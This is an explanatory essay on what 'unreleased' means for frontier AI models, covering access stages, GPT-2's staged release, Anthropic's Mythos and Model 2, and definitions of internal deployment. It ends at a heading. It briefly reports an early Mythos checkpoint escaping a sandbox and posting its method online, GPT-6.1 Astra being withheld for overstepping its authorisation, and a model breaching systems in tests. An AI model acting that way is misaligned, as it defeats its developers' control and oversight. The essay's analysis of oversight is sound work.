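# What "not for release" means for unreleased frontier AI models

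## From training to release: the steps and the words for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. The public usually first encounters a new model on the day it goes on sale, after the company's own staff, and sometimes selected customers, have already worked with it. In 2026 these companies began to disclose models that they use themselves, or share with a few outsiders, but do not offer to everyone. Such models are commonly called "unreleased", which means only that they are not generally available. An unreleased model may run on one research team's machines or be in use at dozens of outside organisations.

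Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without going through its developer. Everyone else sends requests to a machine that someone else controls, as ChatGPT users do. Access to a model therefore has two parts, permission to use it and possession of the weights, and people often have one without the other.

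### Six steps of access

No standards body has set terms for the stages between training a model and selling it, but what large developers do can be divided into six steps. Each step normally gives more people access to the model than the one before.

| Step | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training and testing | The team that builds the model | The developer | Yes |
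| 2. Research use | Other staff who study, test or improve it | The developer | Yes |
| 3. Internal deployment | Staff across the company, for the company's ordinary work | The developer | Yes, at some cost to the work that relies on it |
| 4. Limited release | Outside users whom the developer has selected, on stated terms | Usually only the developer; a partner sometimes receives a copy | Yes, unless a partner has a copy |
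| 5. General availability | Any customer who accepts the ordinary terms | The developer, and possibly cloud companies that host the model for it | Yes, by switching off access |
| 6. Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who downloads them | No |

Research use and internal deployment can involve the same employees but differ in purpose. Probing a model for weaknesses is research, while having it write code for the company's products is deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a system in development, which is not yet operational, and an internally deployed one, which is "performing tasks, and generating value" inside the organisation that made it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment more broadly, as any access or use exclusively for the developing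 organisation, which would include much research use.

At the fourth step, outside researchers may or may not hold a copy of the weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes two arrangements OpenAI used to share its language model GPT-2 with outside researchers in 2019. Under one, a partner signed a non-commercial legal agreement and OpenAI provided the model. Under the other, the partner generated text from the larger versions through a secure interface, which OpenAI could close at any time. When a partner has a copy on its own computers, the developer depends on the partner to keep its word. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls the gating of downloads unreliable because the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass the files on. She still thinks the barrier has some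 value because it makes sharing harder.

General availability rarely gives customers the weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sales through other companies' clouds may place working copies in data centres that the developer does not own, but buyers only send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore still withdraw the model. Solaiman recounts that Meta took down the public demo of its Galactica model within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. The Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls.

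Withdrawing a model stops further use but does not remove what users already have. If a customer has used the model to write a program or find a flaw in someone's software, the program and the knowledge of the flaw remain. If the developer published the weights, users who downloaded them also keep the model itself. They can weaken or remove its safety controls, and the developer has little means of noticing.

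A model can be at more than one step at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities were to stay with a small group of trusted testers, so after the wider rollout one product name covered both general availability and limited release. Internal deployment also continues after a model goes on sale. Google, which now sells Gemini 4 Argon, credits the model with raising code submissions by AI agents inside the company by more than 35%, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports.

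A model can also skip steps. OpenAI gave the largest GPT-2 to selected partners and then published its weights, without selling access in between. BigScience, a research community of more than a thousand people, developed BLOOM in the open, so the model went through almost no closed steps. Sometimes an outsider forces the move to the next step. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to let people use a hosted version before it published the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. A model may also stop at an early step. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues forecast that a growing number of advanced systems would stay inside the companies that build them, possibly for their whole service life, though they acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal use.

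### What counts as one model

Training produces a series of versions of a model, though people speak of "the model" as if there were only one. Developers save versions of the weights as training proceeds, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. They may then train a checkpoint further to make it more helpful or more cautious. Each round of training produces new weights, but many of these versions can share one name.

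Inside a company, it may be unclear where one version of a model ends and the next begins. Customers want a product to behave consistently, which pushes developers towards numbered releases. Kwon and Casper point out that developers don't face this pressure with internal systems. Staff can keep tuning these systems on the company's own data and connecting them to other internal systems, so the system in use can come to differ from the one that was tested.

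The drift can matter for safety. Before Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected organisations in April 2026, its staff used earlier versions in-house. One of these escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment), gained internet access and posted details of its method on public websites. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* takes the episode from Anthropic's system card, the document on capabilities, tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. According to the card, such behaviour is rarer in the final version than in earlier Anthropic models. Both statements can be true because they concern different weights. An incident with an early checkpoint is therefore poor evidence about the version that customers receive, and good test results for the final version don't show that the company was safe while its staff were using the earlier one.

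A developer can also create variants of a model without changing its weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests alters the weights, but placing a filter in front of it does not. Anthropic used the second method in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which it sold generally, and Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that both have the same underlying model. When a Fable 5 user makes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes the safeguards as a layer of configuration, separate from the weights, that Anthropic applies when the model runs.

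So Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5 from the public while selling the public the same weights under another name, and it announced this openly. Anyone who obtained the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the weights behind Mythos 5, without needing to get past the filters. Stix and colleagues distinguish a model, meaning the weights and architecture, from an AI system, which also includes surrounding parts such as prompts and databases that the model can search. If the filters are counted among those parts, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two systems built on one model.

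The version of a model that a company uses internally may have fewer restrictions than any version it sells. According to Kwon and Casper, frontier developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research and development. Developers can also give an internal system powers that no outside customer gets, such as permission to launch training runs.

A developer may sell similar models before and after the version it withholds. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Later that month it held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The version numbers don't show outsiders whether GPT-6.2 was built from the withheld weights or from another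 checkpoint. Xataka adds that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 but had not abandoned it as a line of research. A decision not to release a model applies to one version with one set of safeguards, so the developer can still use that version, train it further, or sell something very similar.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

The best-known early case of a withheld model is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. "We are not releasing the trained model," OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Instead, it published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the larger versions' weights, the training data and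 the training code.

Over the next nine months OpenAI tried what it called staged release, the gradual publication of a family of models of increasing size. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. From May the company also shared the larger versions with selected partners. In its August update OpenAI referred to "the unreleased full-size GPT‑2 model" in the same sentence that named outside research organisations as partners in analysing it. A model could be called "unreleased" even when people outside the company had it, and this is still the case.

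The partners' results informed OpenAI's decision to publish. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, and it published the weights.

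How much the delay achieved is hard to judge. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that researchers were split from the start, with some considering the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, argued that staged release did little good for work so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Her objection seems right for GPT-2, since withholding a model helps only until somebody else builds an equivalent, and several groups were able to. The absence of misuse is weak evidence either way, because a model that writes only passable text may not have been worth misusing.

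Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later moved to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Her 2023 paper replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More openness lets more outsiders examine a model but makes its risks harder to control, while keeping models closed leaves power with the few organisations that can build them. She based the levels on models that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022, so they are most detailed for the stages the public could see. "Fully closed" covers everything from the training team's first experiments to use by the whole company, though Solaiman notes that a system can be closed even to most of the developer's own staff. The six steps above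 split that level into three and make fewer distinctions at the open end.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Release* (2025), distinguishes release from access. Release determines whether a component is available and to whom. Access also depends on whether people have the resources to use the component and whether it is usable and useful to them. For example, the weights of a very large model may be free to download but too large to run on an ordinary computer.

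### Selected users first

After GPT-2, developers chose to test their models, add safeguards and then sell access rather than withhold them. For several years after ChatGPT appeared, launching a model generally meant opening it to everyone. In 2026 the most capable models began to reach selected users first. Anthropic started in April with Mythos Preview. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*) and released GPT-6 Astra the same way in September. Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon, which trusted cyber defenders got 13 days before paying customers (Search Engine Journal, *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*).

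The order resembles GPT-2's staged release, but in 2019 OpenAI released a family of models in order of size and eventually published the weights. In 2026, developers mostly release one model to successive groups of users and keep the weights private. The intervals have also shrunk. Solaiman estimated that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so a 13-day interval is near the bottom of that range. Security may not be the only motive for restricting access. Xataka notes that it also protects a company's lead over its competitors, and that outsiders cannot check claims about a model they cannot use.

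By November 2026, restricted access had become more a permanent tier for certain variants than a waiting period. TecAdmin lists eight models launched between 9 and 18 November, seven of them open to ordinary customers. The eighth, Claude Mythos 5.2, has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5.2 but fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells it only to organisations that pass its checks and to certain enterprise customers. None of the eight came with downloadable weights. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI also restricted its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers that month, and that the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model in the same week.

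## What companies say when a model will not be released

"Not for release" has no agreed meaning. Laws define acts such as deploying a model or placing it on the market, but no law or agreement appears to settle what a company commits to when it announces that a model will stay in-house. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, has no glossary. Readers have to infer the meaning from each company's wording, and small differences in wording matter.

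### Four possible claims

When a company says it is not releasing a model, it may mean that it has no current plan to do so or, more strongly, that it does not intend to. It may have decided against general availability but still let selected outsiders use the model, or it may be promising never to release it. Different evidence would count against each of these claims.

| Claim | Example | What would show it to be false | What a later release would mean |
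|---|---|---|---|
| No present plan | Anthropic on Model 2: "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally" | A release plan that already existed when the company made the statement | Nothing by itself, since plans change |
| No intention | Anthropic on its exploratory models: versions "that we don't intend to release" | Preparations for a launch at that time, such as a price or a date | A change of mind, or insincerity if the release came within days |
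| Decision against general availability | Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Ordinary customers can buy the model while the company says its decision stands | A reversal if the model goes to everyone, no conflict if it goes to selected users |
| Promise never to release | None in Anthropic's statements on Mythos Preview or Model 2 | Any release, at any time | A broken promise |

When a company says it does not plan or intend to release a model, it is describing its position that day, so a release six months later does not prove the statement false. Proof would have to come from something like a launch calendar or a draft price list from the same week, and companies rarely publish those. A company can also truthfully say it has no plans when it wants and expects to sell a model but has not yet set a date or a price.

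Outsiders can more easily check a decision not to make a model generally available, because they can see what is on sale. Mythos Preview is the best example so far. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system exposed Anthropic's draft blog posts about the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts described a slow rollout to a small group of early customers and work to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". So Anthropic was already considering general release before it announced the model. In its April risk assessment, Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "limited-release research preview" that was not available for general access.

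On 28 May, Anthropic said it would offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) notes that the company had earlier called the technology too dangerous for the general public. Anthropic attributed the change to "swift progress" on safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale in June.

That launch was technically consistent with the April decision, because Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. But anyone who took Anthropic to mean that the public should not have a model this capable would have been wrong within about two months. To judge how long a restriction will last, readers can look to the condition attached to it, which in this case was better safeguards.

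### Model 2 and Model 1

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, a periodic account of the risks of all its models, including those that only its staff use. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the report: "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." This statement is broader than the April description of Mythos Preview because "externally" covers selected partners as well as the public, but it is also weaker because "currently" limits it to the time of writing.

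Anthropic then went further, telling Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. On this account, Model 2 is unreleased because Anthropic built it as an experiment and never meant to sell it, rather than because Anthropic withdrew a finished product.

Anthropic wrote that its staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, which means tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools, such as editing files and running programs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also reports that the company's researchers have Model 2 write software and generate training data for AI. Model 2 had therefore been deployed internally, although "exploratory" suggests a model that only a few researchers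 study. If Anthropic trains later products on data from Model 2, the model will have helped shape what customers use.

Within days, other writers made the company's wording firmer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 "is going to be internal-use only". The headline of Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* goes on to claim that Anthropic has decided the world cannot use it. Anthropic's own words, "no current plans", support neither the permanent rule in the first account nor the deliberate refusal in the second.

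#### How capable Model 2 is

Anthropic described Model 2 as "more capable than Mythos 5 in some areas, less capable in others" and slightly more capable overall, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Scores on two measures give more detail. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single number. CoBench, which Anthropic built from problems its staff had already solved, measures the share of problems for which a model finds the root cause.

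| Model | Who could use it by August 2026 | Capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff and selected customers | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic staff and selected customers; the public got the same weights with more safeguards, as Fable 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | Anthropic staff | 162.79 | 62.8% |

The index figures come from *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), which credits them to an online commenter called prinz. They are consistent with the Risk Report's gap of roughly 1.5 points, with wide error bars, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz estimates that 1.5 points is about a month of progress at recent rates.

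On CoBench, Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points and Mythos Preview by 8. Those gaps look much larger than the one on the index, but part of the lead over Mythos Preview may exist because Anthropic left out tasks that Mythos Preview already did reliably. That choice should also have favoured Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview, yet Mythos 5 scored lower, although it is ahead on the index. The two measures evidently test different abilities, or at least one is noisy.

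CoBench covers diagnosis, so Model 2's score of 62.8% is not the share of a researcher's job it can do. A researcher also has to choose questions, design experiments and judge whether a result matters. Model 2 scored 22 points below the reference mark of 85%, which sources explain differently. Mowshowitz calls it the level at which Anthropic thinks a model could fully substitute for its research staff, while 新智元 gives it as the success rate of Anthropic's human researchers. Anthropic concluded that its models had not replaced its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones.

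Anthropic also wrote that Model 2 does not show a jump as large as the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This comparison only sets an upper limit on the improvement, which could be far smaller and still be noticeable to staff who use the model every day. It therefore does not support Mowshowitz's inference that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes.

#### Model 1

The Risk Report also describes a Model 1, which has attracted much less attention. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, inside or outside the company. SiliconANGLE, however, calls Model 1 and Model 2 successors to Mythos 5, which makes both sound more advanced than Mythos 5.

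Anthropic held back two models at the same time and treated them very differently, though the word "unreleased" describes both. Its staff rely on Model 2 every day, while Model 1 has few users anywhere. Anthropic probably didn't withhold Model 1 because it was exceptionally powerful, since the company was already selling the weights of a similar model to the public as Fable 5. A more ordinary explanation is that Model 1 offered too little that was new.

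### GPT-6.1 Astra

The GPT-6.1 Astra update, by contrast, was meant to be a product. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September, after internal tests, because the model had overstepped its authorisation. The company kept the base model, from which it can train further models.

OpenAI's decision is clearer than Anthropic's position on Model 2. OpenAI is known to have had a plan and dropped it. It ran the tests before it decided, and it named the fault. The decision covered only one version, so selling a retrained successor would not reverse it.

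The fault was in how the model behaved rather than how much it could do. Axios reports that in August OpenAI had slowed the release of the original GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI began selling that model in September but reserved its strongest cyber functions for trusted testers. A company can restrict a dangerous skill and sell the rest of the model, but overstepping is harder to restrict because an agent may do it during any task, including a harmless one for an honest customer. This may be why concern about capability delayed the original Astra, while concern about behaviour stopped the other model's release.

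### Why a company might hold a model back

Danger is the reason that gets the most attention, and Anthropic gave it for not releasing Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system", according to Insurance Journal. But how dangerous a model is to release depends partly on its safeguards. In April, Anthropic judged a model with these skills unsafe for the public, and in June it sold one with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model.

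Cost can also limit a model's release. In the leaked drafts, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and expected it to be very expensive for customers too. Serving customers also takes up chips that a company could use for training or for its own staff. Anthropic told Fortune magazine that the documents were early drafts, so they are weak evidence of its final reasoning. They do suggest that Anthropic was already considering cost when it planned a slow rollout, alongside the cyber risks it later stressed in public, so safety may have been a sincere reason but not the only one.

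A model may also be unfinished. To turn a research version into a product, a developer has to train it to behave consistently, test it, document it and support it. The Next Web reports that Model 2 has not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because it wanted the model for its own work. The scores fit this guess, since Model 2 is barely ahead of Mythos 5 on a broad index but well ahead on a test made from Anthropic's own engineering problems. A model specialised in one company's tools and habits might disappoint customers who use different ones.

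Sometimes a launch may not be worth the trouble. A model that is slightly better overall than one already on sale would need its own tests, price and documentation, and a newer model may overtake it before customers have switched. Model 2 was at real risk of being overtaken. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the period the Risk Report covers, and in early September, less than three weeks after publishing the report, it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the system card for those two, Anthropic describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Only Anthropic could confirm whether either one shares weights with Model 2. If one did, the August statement would look doubtful, because companies rarely plan and carry out a launch so quickly.

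Competition also gives a company reason to keep a model to itself. A rival can train its own model on large numbers of the original's answers, a technique called distillation. This can copy much of what made the original expensive to develop, without access to its weights. Outsiders cannot distil a model if they cannot send it requests. Axios reports that the filters on Fable 5 are partly a defence against distillation.

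A good model can also help build the next one. Anthropic says that AI has made its own research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. If it sold Model 2, engineers at rival companies could use the model to speed up their work too. Mowshowitz lists the worry about accelerating others among several good reasons for withholding the model. He adds that relatively few customers have adopted Fable 5, which he thinks makes withholding a stronger model more attractive. Presumably he means that a company loses little revenue by withholding a model few people would buy.

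Anthropic has publicly given only one of these reasons for Model 2, that it was an exploratory version. The others are possible, and several could be true at once.

### Does "unreleased" mean "too dangerous"?

A company's decision to withhold a powerful model is weaker evidence that the model is too dangerous to sell if the company often withholds harmless models too. Many readers infer the danger from the decision alone.

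Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model in a year, two of which are dangerous, and releases one of the harmless ones. Two of the 19 unreleased versions are dangerous, or about 10.5%, compared with 10% of all 20. An outsider who learns that a version is unreleased therefore learns almost nothing about whether it is dangerous, because nearly all the harmless versions are unreleased too.

In an invented example, a company has set launch dates for ten models, one of which is dangerous. It cancels that one, drops a harmless one for commercial reasons and launches the other eight. Half of the cancelled models are dangerous, compared with one in ten at the start. This is why a cancelled launch is much stronger evidence of danger than the mere absence of a launch.

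GPT-6.1 Astra belongs with the cancelled launches, and OpenAI also gave a safety reason. Model 2, by Anthropic's account, is closer to the 19 unreleased versions. But staff use it heavily, unlike a typical discarded experiment, so the company evidently finds it valuable. This makes the explanations based on competition and specialised purpose more plausible, but it is little evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

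The testing record also weakens the inference. According to Xataka, Anthropic did not run its whole set of tests on Model 2 because it did not mean to release the model. If so, Anthropic made that choice before it had most of the evidence, and it cannot have withheld the model because of results from the tests it skipped. When Anthropic approved the model for internal use, it did not find its alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) worse than that of Mythos 5. This finding is only partly reassuring because, as Mowshowitz notes, reviews at this stage are much shorter than those before a public release and rely mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints.

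#### How a safety reason entered the record

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on Model 2, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, states that Anthropic will not release the model to the public "due to increased concerns" about misaligned AI and cybersecurity. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to report the monitor's information as the official view of the OECD or its members.

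The summary departs from Anthropic's words twice. Anthropic said it had no current plans to release the model, and the summary turned this into a flat statement that the model will not be released. The summary also supplies a cause that Anthropic had not given. In the same report, Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But it attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and it repeated that explanation in its September system card without referring to Model 2. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

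The error probably arose because Anthropic disclosed in one document both that it had a strong model it did not plan to sell and that it had raised a risk rating. News stories reported the two together, and the words "due to" presented them as cause and effect. Human writers made similar inferences. Xataka reported that Anthropic had skipped tests because it did not intend to release Model 2, but wrote in the same article that the people responsible for the model considered it too powerful for the public. Axios tied Anthropic's admission of reduced confidence to Model 2, whereas 新智元 presented it as part of the company's general assessment of automated research.

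Safety may still have played a part. Anthropic did not say that Model 2 would be safe to sell. Before the report came out, it had also disclosed that an unreleased model carried out one of the breaches during cybersecurity tests, though SiliconANGLE's account of the disclosure does not identify that model as Model 2. The OECD entry adds no evidence for the safety explanation, because it summarizes news reports about Anthropic's own document.

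### The charge that it is marketing

Sceptics see such announcements as a sales technique. A company says it has something extraordinary, declines to show it and lets curiosity build until the launch. The outlet 新智元 suspects that Model 2 is the start of another such cycle. It recalls that Anthropic's statement in April that it had no plans to release Mythos publicly was followed by a restricted programme for selected organisations and then Fable 5.

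Companies have a motive to publicize a model that nobody outside can try, since it may still persuade investors that they are ahead. In March, The Decoder expected Anthropic and OpenAI to time their strongest models to suit the stock market listings they were planning for later in the year. After the August report, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if it did not pause internally. This is useful publicity for a company seeking investors, and Anthropic got it without selling anything new.

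The charge that these statements are advertising is stronger for Mythos than for Model 2. The leaked Mythos documents were draft blog posts announcing a model with "dramatically higher scores" than its predecessor, while the description of Model 2 as "slightly more capable overall" is weak advertising. Model 2 also appeared in a long report that included embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic admitted that it had run about 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. It also corrected its February risk rating, which it now considered too favourable. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, came to value them because Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to.

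An announcement can be honest and still serve as publicity, so it is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check it. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were specific enough for the research organisation Epoch AI to analyse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding weaknesses in software from writing code that exploits them. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both, but a model could improve sharply at one without the other. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim at least produced mathematics that other people can examine.

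Outsiders can check less about Model 2. Anthropic built CoBench from its own internal problems and calculates its own version of the index, so outsiders cannot repeat either measurement. An outside review of the Risk Report could have helped, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request one, had not done so when the report came out.

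## Research use and deployment inside the company

Model 2 could be both an experiment and an everyday tool, because one team may study a model while another works with it. "Research" and "deployment" therefore describe uses of a model. The difference matters because many tests, company policies and laws apply only when a company deploys a model.

### Research on a model and research with it

Research use means studying the model, while internal deployment means using it to do the company's work. An engineer who asks a model for help with dangerous chemistry to test whether it refuses is studying the model. Building AI is an AI company's main work, so much of what its staff call research is deployment, such as having a model write training code for its successor.

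One way to distinguish research use from deployment is to ask whether the company would still want the output if it revealed nothing about the model. A thousand answers to chemistry questions are useful only as evidence of how the model behaves, while working code is useful whatever it shows about the model. Stix and colleagues report that Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only inside the company, on Instagram and Facebook. This was clearly deployment, even though no customer ever used the tool, because Meta needed the tests for its apps.

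Sometimes a company wants the output for both reasons, so the use is research and deployment at once. Most of the disputes are about such cases.

### How researchers draw the line

Published definitions of internal deployment differ on whether the developer must be the only user. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define it broadly, while Kwon and Casper limit it to operational systems, but both definitions require exclusive use by the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. It defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" in the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These include machine-learning engineering, generating training data,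 evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems.

| Does this count as internal deployment? | Stix and colleagues | Kwon and Casper | Charnock and colleagues | Test: does the model do the company's work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff probe an unreleased model for weaknesses | Yes | No | No | No |
| An unreleased model writes code to train its successor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
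| A model that customers can also buy writes that code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased model drafts routine marketing copy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Charnock and colleagues argue that for most concerns it doesn't matter whether outsiders can use the model too. Either way, the public has the same interest in how much autonomy the model has inside the company and what controls surround it. They would reserve the term "unreleased models" for those that only, or almost only, the developer can use. Such models pose a separate problem, because outsiders can hardly judge how capable the best of them are or what someone could do with them if they were stolen.

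This seems right, because releasing a model does not make it safer to use on training code, although customers may find faults that staff missed. Kwon and Casper's own first example is Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, being used on private code inside a company like Anthropic. This example fits their definition only if the internal setup, with its special access, counts as a different system from the one customers buy.

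The definition by privileged tasks also has a gap. Kwon and Casper worry about a company using a powerful internal system to study its users' private behaviour and make its service harder to stop using. That work has little to do with building AI, so it appears to fall outside the list of privileged tasks. A definition based on the company's work in general would include it, but would also include writing marketing copy.

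### Five criteria and the cases they get wrong

Outsiders can't see what a company wants from a model, and its staff may disagree about that. A more visible marker of when deployment starts would be convenient.

Using the company's stated purpose to distinguish research from deployment gives the wrong answer when staff test a new model by giving it real work, a common practice in software companies. An engineer may spend a week looking for the model's faults while adding the code it writes to the company's systems. The company then depends on what the model wrote, even though the stated purpose is testing. Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem when a company uses a system to speed up work on its successor and calls that use research, although its function is operational.

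Deployment usually involves more people than research does, but the number of users is not a reliable way to tell them apart. Research can involve thousands of users if a company asks its whole staff to try to break a model, and deployment can involve only a small team that puts an agent in charge of training runs. Stix and colleagues compare access for the whole company, for selected teams and for a few leaders, and expect little or no meaningful oversight when only a few leaders have access. They add that a model's users may be other AI systems, perhaps exclusively, in which case the model could be in constant use without any employees using it.

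Permissions look more promising for telling deployment from research use, since a model that can change the company's code seems deployed and one in a sealed test environment does not. Stix and colleagues divide permissions into reading information and using resources, writing new code, and carrying out actions such as adding that code to the company's repository. They had no public evidence of which permissions internal systems have. But a model with almost none of these permissions can still write training data, which can affect every later model that learns from it. And researchers who want to know whether a model would abuse an administrator's permissions have to give it those permissions or a convincing imitation.

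How long a company uses a model internally also doesn't show whether the use is research or deployment. Using a model to review a piece of code is deployment, even if the review takes seconds. By contrast, OpenAI kept its speech generation model, Voice Engine, inside the company for more than a year at least partly to study it. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI finished the model in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, after using the first prototype for safety research and to plan safeguards. OpenAI also had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but that figure alone doesn't show whether staff were testing the model or using it for their work.

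Where a model's output goes is the most informative of the five criteria, because errors and sabotage can spread when the model's work enters a product or a later model. But this criterion would count ordinary training as deployment. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's output always goes into its own next version. The criterion would also miss a model that advises executives on strategy, since its advice enters neither a product nor a model.

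A regulator could combine several signs. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the organisation relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These questions are relevant, but regulators would depend on the company for the answers. The alternative is a mechanical threshold, such as applying certain duties once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run a model. This would be harder for companies to game, but it could catch extensive harmless use and miss a small amount of dangerous use.

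Any such rule also needs a starting date, and Kwon and Casper point out that there may not be one, because staff can move from trying a model to relying on it without anyone making a decision. But a company can create a starting point. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal deployment. That is very short for a test, but it meant that somebody had to decide when wide use would begin.

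### OpenAI's long-horizon model

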